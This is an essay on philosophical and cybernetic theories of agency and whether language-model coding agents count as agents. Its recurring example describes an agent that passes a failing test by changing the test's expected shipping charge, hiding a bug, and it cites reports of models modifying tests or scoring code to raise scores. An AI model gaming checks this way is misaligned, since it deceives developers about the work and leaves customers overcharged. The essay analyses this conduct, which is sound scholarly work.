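# Theories of agency and their application to artificial agents

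## What it means to call software an agent

A theory of agency explains what makes something an agent, meaning a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Adult humans are the standard example. Animals, companies, thermostats and computer programs are harder cases, and much of the disagreement between theories is about which of them count as agents, and why. Philosophers have discussed action since Aristotle, but most theories now in use date from the 1940s or later. They come from cybernetics, philosophy, biology and computer science, where researchers were often trying to answer quite different questions. The subject has recently gained practical importance because software companies now sell programs built on language models (neural networks trained to continue text) and call them agents. These programs edit files, run code and send messages, often with nobody watching each step.

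### Two uses of the word

Computer scientists mostly take their definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. UMBC's *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, repeats it: an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon it through actuators. That is a very wide net. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a revision of slides that accompany the textbook, lists humans, robots and thermostats together as examples, and puts the idea in one line:

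f : P* → A

P is the set of percepts, the inputs a system can receive at one moment. P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. The function f assigns an action to every possible history of inputs. Roli's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, left and right. If it starts on the left square, it sucks if it finds dirt and moves right if the square is clean. The designer adds a performance measure, which scores how things turn out. A rational agent does as well as possible on that measure, and the vacuum cleaner can be one without wanting clean squares.

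Some computer scientists have found broad definitions of an agent too inclusive. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, looked for a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They required an autonomous agent to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. This excludes a program that reads a file once and prints a result, but it includes a thermostat, which suggests that the "its own agenda" condition excludes less than it seems to. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* instead treats purpose as a modelling assumption. A designer may model a dog as purposive in one application and as part of the surroundings in another.

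Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for something that performs *actions*, and the hard part is to say which behaviour counts as action. A patient who kicks a ball is acting, but a patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee is not. This contrast makes it easy to confuse two questions that Wong separates in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025): whether a particular behaviour is an action, and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped the second question because they studied healthy adult humans, and nobody doubts that they can act. For software, that question has to come first, and Wong criticises Russell and Norvig for starting from an "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents.

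The complaint is slightly unfair to the textbook. People can use a stipulated definition to organise designs without defending it, but they need to defend it if they draw conclusions from it about intention or blame, as some do. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers, singles out the phrase "the agent decided". The phrase describes a program as though it had intentions, which the engineers' word "agent" does not imply, and it names no person who is accountable for the result.

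### The standard theory of action

The modern philosophical use comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, the question is a request for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a why-question about something a person did, but gives a cause rather than a reason. A person can also reject the question by replying "I did not know I was doing that", but someone who replies "For no particular reason" accepts the question and answers it.

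What a person knows about an action depends on how one describes it. In Anscombe's example, a man at a pump moves his arm up and down, and in doing so pumps contaminated water, refills a house's supply, and poisons the people who live there. Each later description can give the intention behind the one before it. Anscombe also imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She uses this reply to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them.

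Anscombe denied that motives are causes. Davidson disagreed in a 1963 paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (usually a desire, but sometimes a sense of duty or a passing whim) and believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and held that it causes the action. It also justifies the action in the limited sense that it shows what counted in favour of the action from the agent's point of view.

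The argument for adding causation is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes Gus the Barber can supply both. Either desire, with the matching belief, would justify going to Gus, but Larry went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, this means that his desire for a haircut and his belief that Gus could give him one caused him to go. Opponents who explain action by goals rather than causes reply that Larry would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair. Causal theorists then ask what makes those conditionals true, if not a cause, and the dispute has not moved much beyond this point.

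On Davidson's view, which with later refinements became the standard theory of action, an action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Many versions now put an intention, a commitment to a course of action, between the desire and the movement. The phrase "in the right way" has given the most trouble, and Davidson showed why in a 1973 essay. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slackens and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he never chose to let go. Davidson despaired of defining "the right way" precisely enough to exclude such cases.

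In a 1978 paper, reprinted as *The problem of action* (1988), Harry Frankfurt accepted that actions, like other events, have causes, but disagreed with philosophers who held that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it is happening. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this view and quotes Frankfurt's best-known illustration, a driver coasting downhill. The driver is content with the car's speed and direction and never touches a control. The car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to correct its course. The opening of the climber's hand is not under the climber's guidance, because the hand would have opened in the same way even if the rope had been sticky or the other man's harness had been safely clipped to the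 rock.

Several causal theorists have made guidance part of "the right way", requiring the desire to keep steering the movement after setting it off. Di Nucci thinks a theory that needs a separate condition about control no longer defines action by its causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), in turn, finds fault with every guidance theory proposed so far. One weakness is visible in Frankfurt's own examples. A pupil that widens as the light fades is adjusting to circumstances, but as Carafa explains in a commentary on Frankfurt, this is not an action, because the person is not guiding it. The theory therefore relies on a distinction between guidance by a person and guidance by a mechanism inside the person. That distinction is intuitive enough for people, but whether a machine itself guides its behavior, or only some mechanism inside it does, is most of what we want to know when we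 ask whether it is an agent.

These theories all began from human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory seems too demanding because some simple organisms plausibly act without having beliefs or desires, at least if beliefs and desires are inner states that represent the world. Its defenders can reply that it covers only intentional agency. According to Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), starting from human beings makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary kinds of agency. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. When he argued for this in 1982, it ruled out both dogs and machines. It no longer rules out machines so quickly, but Davidson never claimed that language was sufficient for having beliefs and desires.

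### How a language-model agent works

The core of a language-model agent is the trained model, a very large set of numbers that stays fixed while the agent runs. Developers set those numbers by training the model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, then adjust them using human ratings or automatic rewards. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible next word or fragment is. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

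The prompt is the text given to the model. For an agent, it contains standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request, and a record of the run so far. Programmers often add a file of rules for the project. Cheong and colleagues discuss one common format, AGENTS.md, and note that nobody yet knows whether agents follow the ethical instructions developers write there. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything meant to affect the next step has to be in the prompt.

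A model on its own only produces text. What turns the text into deeds is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies its loop, memory, tools and permissions. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model's output includes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs: open this file, replace that line, run these tests.
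3. The harness recognises the format, checks whether the user's settings permit the operation, and carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result (the contents of the file, say, or an error message) to the prompt and starts again.

The loop ends when an output contains no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

This is an agent by the textbook definition, since its percepts are pieces of text and its actions are tool calls. The choice of each word usually involves chance, so the same history can lead to different actions, and f must give the probability of each action instead of a single action. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to ask how much agency a system has, and in which respects. They list seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from results,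 and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum scores low on most of them, and current AI agents score much higher. But Chai and Railton add that people still mostly set the goals, as when an engineer gives a coding agent its task, while the system works out the sub-goals and the plan.

### One instruction, two runs

A small example will help compare the theories. An online shop is meant to ship orders of 50 euros or more for free and charge 5 euros for shipping smaller ones. The programmer mistakenly typed "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for shipping. The shop has a test suite, a collection of short programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the correct one. The test for a 50-euro order fails because the code returns a shipping charge of 5 euros instead of 0. A developer tells a coding agent to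 make the failing test suite pass.

In one run, the agent opens the test and then the code, corrects the comparison, and runs the suite again. In another run, from the same instruction, it opens the test, changes the expected charge from 0 to 5, and runs the suite again. Both runs end with the agent truthfully telling the developer that all tests now pass. Cheong and colleagues cite a report by Von Arx and others that leading models have done something similar to the second run, modifying tests or scoring code to raise their scores.

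The engineers' definition doesn't by itself distinguish between the runs, because their rationality depends on the performance measure. They are equally rational if the measure is the number of passing tests, but only the first is rational if it is the number of customers who pay the right amount. The definition doesn't specify who chooses the measure.

Anscombe's account is more useful here. In the second run the agent changes a digit, and in doing so makes the test agree with the code, makes the suite pass, and conceals a fault. An agent that is asked whether it concealed the fault intentionally and replies "I was only making the tests pass" has given the same answer as the man at the pump. Anscombe also held that someone cannot do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't produce the second. A developer could therefore check what the agent intends by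 interrupting the second run to point out that the new number will leave customers overcharged. If the agent carried on editing, a correct program was never its aim. If it stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because the interruption is itself new text in the prompt and may have worked as a fresh instruction.

The standard theory runs into trouble sooner, because it requires that a desire and a belief caused the edit. Suppose that just before changing the test the agent writes, "This expected value looks out of date, so I will correct it." A desire for accurate tests and a belief that this one was out of date would justify the edit. So would a desire for a passing suite and a belief that the test was the quickest thing to change. Or there may have been no such pair, only a habit that training strengthened because similar edits had earned rewards. As with Larry's haircut and cream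 soda, we can't tell which of these caused the edit from the written sentence alone.

It is evidence of a kind, though. A sentence that comes before the tool call is part of the prompt from which the model computes the call, so, unlike a reason given afterwards, it can literally be one of the causes of the edit. An experimenter can delete or reverse the sentence and see whether the edit still follows. Yet even a clear effect would leave the climber's problem unsolved. In a third run, the agent might write that deleting the failing test would make the suite pass, but that the developer would object. Models tend to continue patterns already in their prompts, so the mere appearance of the delete command might make it a more likely next output. If the deletion came about like that, a stated aim and a stated belief would have caused an act that fits them, but not through any weighing of reasons.

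Anscombe illustrates the underlying doubt with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the basket differs from the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, and if it differs from the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The reasons in an agent's transcript could guide its actions, as the shopper's list does, or only record them, as the detective's does, and reading the transcript will not show which.

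Guidance has the advantage of not depending on what the agent writes. In both runs, if an edit introduces a typing error, the error message enters the prompt and the next tool call usually repairs it. Frankfurt looked for corrections of this kind. However, they don't show whether the goal is a passing test suite or a correct program, because both usually require the same repairs. It also isn't obvious who is doing the guiding, since the harness runs the loop, the model supplies the corrections, and the developer chose the target.

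Any theory used to decide whether the shop's coding agent really is an agent should answer three questions. First, what makes behaviour goal-directed, meaning organised around bringing about an outcome rather than merely ending in one? Second, does the goal belong to the developer, the company that trained the model, or the system itself? Third, what has the goal, the model alone, the model together with its harness, or a larger arrangement that includes the developer?

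## Purpose defined as feedback, from 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. Many scientists of the 1940s avoided talk of purpose because explaining behaviour by a future goal can seem to put the cause after its effect. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

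The three men considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Since this definition covers almost everything, they then divided behaviour into classes.

Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed not to be, and a clock is not purposeful either, because its hands do not move towards any final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "can interpret" was vague, but thought the concept of purpose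 had a basis in physiology, because a person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, not particular muscle contractions.

Next they asked whether signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A snake strikes too fast for this, but the torpedo keeps adjusting its course. They called only behaviour with such corrections "teleological", the traditional term for goal-directed. Some of this behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

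The correcting process is negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal drives behaviour that reduces that difference. This removes the puzzle of how a future goal could cause present behaviour, because a present error causes each movement.

### A thermostat at 20 degrees

A thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees, and the room is at 16. At each step, the thermostat subtracts the room's temperature from the set point to get the error, and the heater warms the room by half the error. Most household thermostats switch the heating on and off instead, but this version shows the principle more clearly. The room loses no heat except after the third step, when someone briefly opens a window and the temperature drops by 1.5 degrees.

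| Step | Temperature | Error | Change before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | +0.5 from the heater, −1.5 from the window |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | +1 |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

A draught from an open window widens the gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting. The thermostat has no rule about windows, but it turns on the heating by the same rule it used to warm the room in the first place.

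If the device corrects a fraction g of the error at each step, the next error is (1 − g) times the present one. With g = 0.5, the error halves each time. If g is greater than 2, and the device can cool as well as heat, every correction overshoots by more than the last. With g = 2.5, the errors run 4, −6, 9, −13.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues likened these growing swings to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, so their definition of purpose gave physiologists a hypothesis to investigate.

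The online shop's failing test also produces an error signal, the difference between the expected shipping charge and the charge the code computes. Correcting the code removes the difference, but so does changing the expected charge, which is like turning the dial down to 16 in a cold room. A thermostat cannot turn its own dial, but a coding agent can change the expected charge if the harness lets it edit test files. Feedback explains why the agent keeps working until the tests pass and then stops. Like Frankfurt's guidance, though, it does not distinguish the run in which the agent corrects the code from the run in which it changes the test.

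### Too many goals, and a missing mouse

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that far too many things would count as purposeful under these definitions. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) points out that even a motionless object would be "behaving" if things around it moved. The 1943 paper also left "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary usage any two things that are mutually related are correlated. On that reading, a clock whose spring runs down at half past three has reached a final condition correlated with a time of day, so stopping then was its goal. Taylor suspected that people can identify a machine's goal only by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

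Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their answer to the point about human purposes. An engineer might design a weapon that, contrary to the engineer's intentions, steers towards innocent people, and its behaviour would still be directed at them. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also extended purpose to some passive objects, such as a compass needle, which made the requirements for having a purpose even weaker.

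Later philosophers in this tradition, among them Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, replaced "correlation" with two requirements. In Tugby's summary, a system must be plastic, reaching the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, compensating for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A hunting falcon meets both requirements, but so does a pendulum, which comes to rest in the same position wherever it starts and even if someone pushes it along the way. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts the pendulum with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, and takes it as obvious that only the woodpecker has a goal. The 1943 paper could exclude the pendulum because a pendulum supplies no energy of its own, but anyone who accepts the compass needle as goal-directed cannot exclude the pendulum for that reason.

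In 1963 Israel Scheffler raised the opposite problem, a goal that never appears. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but there is no mouse. Unlike the torpedo, the cat gets no signals from its target, so there is no error for feedback to reduce. Its crouching also doesn't show what it is waiting for, because crouching would suit catching a bird equally well.

One repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out, but the cat might also pounce on a bird or a toy on a string, and a frightened cat might run from the mouse. A philosopher can add that conditions must be suitable, but "suitable" may then mean only that the cat would pursue its goal, which makes the claim true by definition. Tugby concludes that the obvious versions of this repair either meet counterexamples or become trivial. Tugby therefore explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real disposition of certain systems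 that no set of statements about what they would do can replace.

### Repair by history

Other philosophers defined purpose by a thing's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing is *for* something if it is there because it has that effect. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan developed a related theory based on copying, in which an item's function is whatever earlier items of its kind did that explains why copies of them still exist. The cat's crouch is for catching mice because crouching at holes has caught mice for this cat or its ancestors. It keeps that function even if no mouse ever appears again.

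Wright's formula needs restricting. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) repeats a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a gas hose leaks and the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because of its effect, yet nobody would say it is there to poison people. Nicholas Shea therefore allows only certain histories, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. He argues that these build complex systems that can reliably produce an outcome in varied conditions.

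Cyberneticians could observe a purpose in present behaviour, but a theorist who adopts this historical repair has to know where the behaviour came from. On the historical view, if a perfect replica of a cat formed by chance, its crouching would have no purpose. Butlin accepts that a replica of a human being formed by chance would likewise not be an agent at first.

Fred Dretske used history to explain how a thought can cause an action because of what the thought is about. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is a fall in temperature. The structuring cause is whatever set up the thermostat to respond by turning on the heating instead of ringing a bell, in this case the electrician who wired it.

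A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. If the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, learning connects that state to pecking, because the state occurs when red pellets are present. From then on, a pellet triggers a peck, but past learning explains why the bird responds to pellets by pecking. Dretske held that the inner state now represents red pellets, and he was willing to call it a belief. A thermostat also has an inner state that tracks its surroundings, but an engineer connected that state to what the thermostat does. For that reason, Dretske did not think that thermostats act, although the computer scientist John McCarthy credited them with simple beliefs.

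Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. One answer is that without the learning requirement, plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would count as agents. As Butlin concedes, this answer is not very satisfying, since it preserves the intuition that plants are not agents without explaining it.

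In the coding agent, a failed test triggers the next edit. The model responds this way because of its training, so on Dretske's view, anyone who wants to know the agent's goal should look at what happened in training.

### Rewards and goals

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its developers used supervised learning, in which a program compares each output with the correct label and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Through this training, AlexNet acquired inner states that go with pictures of pandas, and those states came to produce the answer "panda" because they go with such pictures. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, even though it isn't pursuing anything.

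According to Butlin, the image classifier is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs do affect its later inputs. The system receives a numerical reward that shows how well it is doing, but it is not told the correct output, and it has to learn to do things that are rewarded only later.

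One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate to reduce this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a system gets a reward of 10 for an edit that makes a test pass, and nothing for opening the file beforehand. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. The first time the edit succeeds, its error is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. The next time the system opens the file, the error for opening it is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. Opening the file has acquired a value because it makes the rewarded edit possible.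 This is negative feedback, as in the thermostat, but it corrects the system's own tendencies instead of a room's temperature.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if it selects outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and that tends to increase some form of feedback over a whole series of interactions. All such systems have goals, and they keep them when training ends because their learning history still explains what they do. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

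A language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent on this definition, because its predictions during training never changed the text it received next. But developers now also train coding models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each tool call affects the text that comes back. They typically score a whole attempt and make the outputs that led to high scores more likely. This differs from Q-learning, but Butlin considers a similar method sufficient for agency. That method averages the total reward that followed each action.

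Suppose the developers of the shop's coding agent rewarded it whenever a test suite passed. Correct programs usually pass, so training will have strengthened some habits that produce correct programs and others that merely produce passes. One way to decide what these habits are for is to ask which effect the reward depended on. A faulty program that passed would have earned the reward, and a correct program that failed would not, which suggests that the goal is to pass tests. But the agent would also have earned the reward if the scoring software had recorded a pass by mistake, which suggests that the goal is the reward itself. Butlin does describe the goals of such systems in terms of greater reward. However, nobody gives the agent rewards when it works for the shop, so if reward is its goal, it is like Scheffler's cat, waiting at a hole from which nothing will come.

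There is reason to doubt that last step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the widespread assumption that maximising a reward signal can capture all goals and purposes. Even if it could, a reward that describes a goal need not be what the system pursues. Butlin also says that the account is not about having a goal in mind. It supplies a standard for judging a system's outputs, but that standard doesn't predict what the agent will do when tampering with a test is the quickest way to pass it.

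The developer's instruction adds another standard. The same model may repair tests for one user and draft letters for another, so training cannot have given it each of these goals separately. Millikan's theory can account for such cases. Natural selection gave the chameleon a mechanism for matching its background, so on a brown branch the mechanism has the function of producing that branch's shade, even if no chameleon has been that shade before. Similarly, if training strengthened a habit of doing what users ask, the developer's request gives the agent the function of doing what this developer wants, which presumably includes charging customers the right amount. The run that changed the expected charge failed by that standard, though it succeeded by the standard of reward for passing tests. Both standards can come from one training history, and that history may not determine which takes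 priority.

Butlin's view also has the awkward consequence that two systems can behave alike even though only one is an agent. Developers often train a small model by supervised learning to imitate a larger one's transcripts. The small model might make exactly the same edits to the shop's code, but Butlin holds that such a mimic is not an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to consequences. That distinction is of little use to a developer who wants to predict what the small model will do next.

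### Active inference

Active inference, which Karl Friston and others developed in theoretical neurobiology, is a modern descendant of the cybernetic account. It replaces the set point with a probability distribution over observations, which gives high probabilities to those the system prefers. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), measured in bits. If a heating system gives a warm room a probability of 0.9 and a cold room 0.1, a warm reading has a surprise of about 0.15 bits and a cold one about 3.3, so warming the room reduces surprise. Surprise in this sense is relative to the system's preferences, so a cold reading is surprising even if the system was sure that the room was cold.

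Since the system has to choose before it knows the result, it compares plans by a quantity called expected free energy, which one can write as

G = expected surprise − expected information gain

and picks the plan with the lowest G. Information gain is the amount by which the system expects to reduce its uncertainty about the state of the world. A thermostat never looks for information, but an active-inference system may do so before it goes after what it prefers.

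In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose using this framework to describe agency in AI systems. They borrow the idea from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and identify which of its parameters account for the symptoms. Their requirements for agency, drawn largely from Davidson, are that an agent's actions arise from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be explained by them. In an active-inference system, probabilities over hidden states serve as beliefs, and preferred observations as desires.

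Their demonstration is a small simulated maze with cheese and an electric shock placed at random on opposite sides. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it cannot leave that side and sees the same thing from then on. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue first because doing so yields one bit of information.

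Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a choice of action could carry about the next observation:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the mutual information between the action A and the observation O, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. If n actions lead to n distinct and certain results, empowerment is log₂ n. At the start, left and right offer the same gamble, so the agent effectively has two options and an empowerment of 1 bit. In a trap it has 0 bits. After it sees the cue, its three actions have three different results, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three cases intermediate, low and high agency.

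The figures reflect the agent's position in the maze more than the agent itself. The same program moves from intermediate agency to low or high agency in a single step, and a program that gambles, finds the cheese and keeps it permanently ends up with no agency. Wilson and colleagues left the agent's preferences out of the calculation. They acknowledge that if they had counted only what the agent would actually do, a competent agent that wants the cheese would always score 0. The result also depends on how a programmer divides up the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has moved.

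The paper also concludes that people can control systems with no empowerment only by external constraints, while controlling highly empowered ones requires influencing their preferences. The simulation doesn't test any form of control, and the coding agent is a counterexample to the second claim. If the developer withdraws the agent's permission to edit test files, the agent cannot change the expected charge, however empowered it was before.

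A more basic difficulty is that a language model contains no list of beliefs and preferences to read off, whereas Wilson and colleagues wrote the maze agent's themselves. Researchers could still fit an active-inference model to a coding agent's behaviour, and it might capture something real, since opening the test before editing anything is much like visiting the cue. But, as with the standard theory, more than one pairing of preference and belief would explain the changed charge. Wilson and colleagues attribute any strange behaviour in an active-inference agent to its beliefs, preferences or assumptions, never to how it chooses. A researcher can therefore find some combination of these to fit almost any behaviour, and will need other evidence to tell which combination is right.

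## Predicting by belief and desire, from 1971

People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires every day, and they are usually right, though they know nothing about the other person's brain and little about their past. Daniel Dennett built a theory on that success in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition leaves out whether the system "really" has them, because that makes no difference to the prediction.

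### Three ways to predict a chess program

Someone playing against a chess computer wants to know its next move. Dennett described three strategies for predicting it, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the computer's physical state. This would work in principle, but nobody could trace every current through the circuits, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns. A player who sees the computer standing in flood water can predict that it won't reply. From the design stance, the player ignores the materials and assumes that each part works as designed, for example by following the program's instructions with pencil and paper. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then works out its best move.

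Suppose the computer can take a knight, but its opponent can then take a rook. By the usual count a knight is worth 3 points and a rook 5, so the exchange costs the computer 2 points. Someone using the intentional stance would predict that the computer will leave the knight alone. But a player who has read the program may know that it never calculates the opponent's reply. Such a program counts only the gain of 3 points and takes the knight. The intentional stance fails here because it assumes the program is well designed, and this one is not. If the program does calculate replies, the two stances give the same prediction, and the intentional stance takes much less work.

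In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out a method for predicting from the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, which is mostly the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor then works out what it ought to want, which for people begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The prediction is that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. This method often picks out a single act, and where it doesn't, it can still rule out most of the alternatives. In a typical chess position, for example, only about half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit.

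These predictions depend on what a system ought to do, so their success reveals little about how it works. Dennett was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five, and he expected the same of any Martians he could talk to. He compared belief-and-desire language in science to a loan. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends another a message assumes something clever enough to read it, and must repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reading. An engineer who says that a coding agent "understood the error message" also assumes an ability that must be explained by a mechanism.

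### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued on practical grounds in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if done conservatively. His best-known example is a thermostat with exactly three beliefs: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. Its only goal is for the room to be OK.

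McCarthy knew that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but the example is simple enough to show what an ascription involves. The need arises with larger programs, because even someone who has the whole program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may take far too long. "It believes the file is already saved" may then be the best available summary of that state. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, wherever each was useful, instead of asking whether a machine has a mind.

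Dennett thought it generous to credit a thermostat with even three beliefs about a room. It has no concept of heat, and an engineer could use the same device to control the water level in a tank. Suppose engineers give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett saw no point between thermostats and people at which real belief begins.

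Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, fitted the idea into computer engineering. Engineers already described computers at several levels, such as electronics, logic circuits and programs, and could usually work at one level without thinking about those below. In *The Knowledge Level*, which began as a lecture in 1980, Newell (1981) added a level above the program. A description at this level mentions only a system's goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The level's one law, the principle of rationality, is that a system selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Dennett had described a strategy that an observer adopts, whereas Newell thought the levels were features of the systems themselves.

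Newell's law does not determine which action an agent will take when two actions both lead to its goal. An agent whose only goal is a passing test suite might correct the shop's code or change the test. If it also aims to charge customers the right amount, only correcting the code serves both goals. This account describes the difference between the two runs precisely, but only for someone who already knows the agent's goals.

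### When a pattern is real

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett with the example of imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from the motion of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict what people do. If believing something only means being predictable from the intentional stance, then people seem to have beliefs for us but not for the Martians.

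Dennett replied that the Martians could correctly predict each finger movement and vocal cord vibration of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and still miss that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. In another of his examples, a woman answers the telephone and asks her husband to pick up some wine on the way home because his boss is coming to dinner. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the eavesdropper's success would look like magic to it.

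In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real, and not just convenient, if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a list of every detail, even with the exceptions added.

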